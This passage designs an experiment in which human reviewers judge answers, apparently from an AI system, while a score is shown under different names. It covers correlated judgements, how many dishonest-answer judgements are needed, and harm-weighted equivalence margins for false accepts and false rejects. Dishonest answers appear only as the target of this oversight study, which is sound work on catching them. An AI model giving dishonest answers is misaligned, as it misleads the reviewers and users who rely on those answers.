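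Real reviewers are scarce, and extra judgements from the same few people add little. If 20 reviewers make 500 judgements each and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the 10,000 judgements are worth about 196 independent ones. Each reviewer should therefore see the score under every name, one period per name and in random order, so that the analysis can compare the same person's judgements under different names. Some reviewers will notice when the name changes, so the analysis should also look separately at the first period, before any change.

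Dishonest answers may be scarce too. A 3-point margin requires roughly 4,000 judgements of dishonest answers under each name. If 5% of answers are dishonest, collecting that many would take 80,000 reviews for each name. Adding known dishonest answers reduces the number of reviews needed, but it may make reviewers more suspicious than usual, so part of the experiment should keep the usual share of dishonest answers.

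Before collecting data, the designer has to set an equivalence margin for each kind of error, based on how much harm that error does. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 answers a month, of which 500 are dishonest. A 3-point rise in the false accept rate would let through 15 more dishonest answers, while a 3-point rise in the false reject rate would block 285 more honest ones. If accepting one dishonest answer does as much harm as blocking ten honest ones, a 3-point margin for false accepts is equivalent to a margin of 150 out of 9,500, or about 1.6 points, for false rejects. The team can treat two names as interchangeable if the 90% intervals for the differences between them lie within ±3 points for false accepts and ±1.6 points for false rejects.
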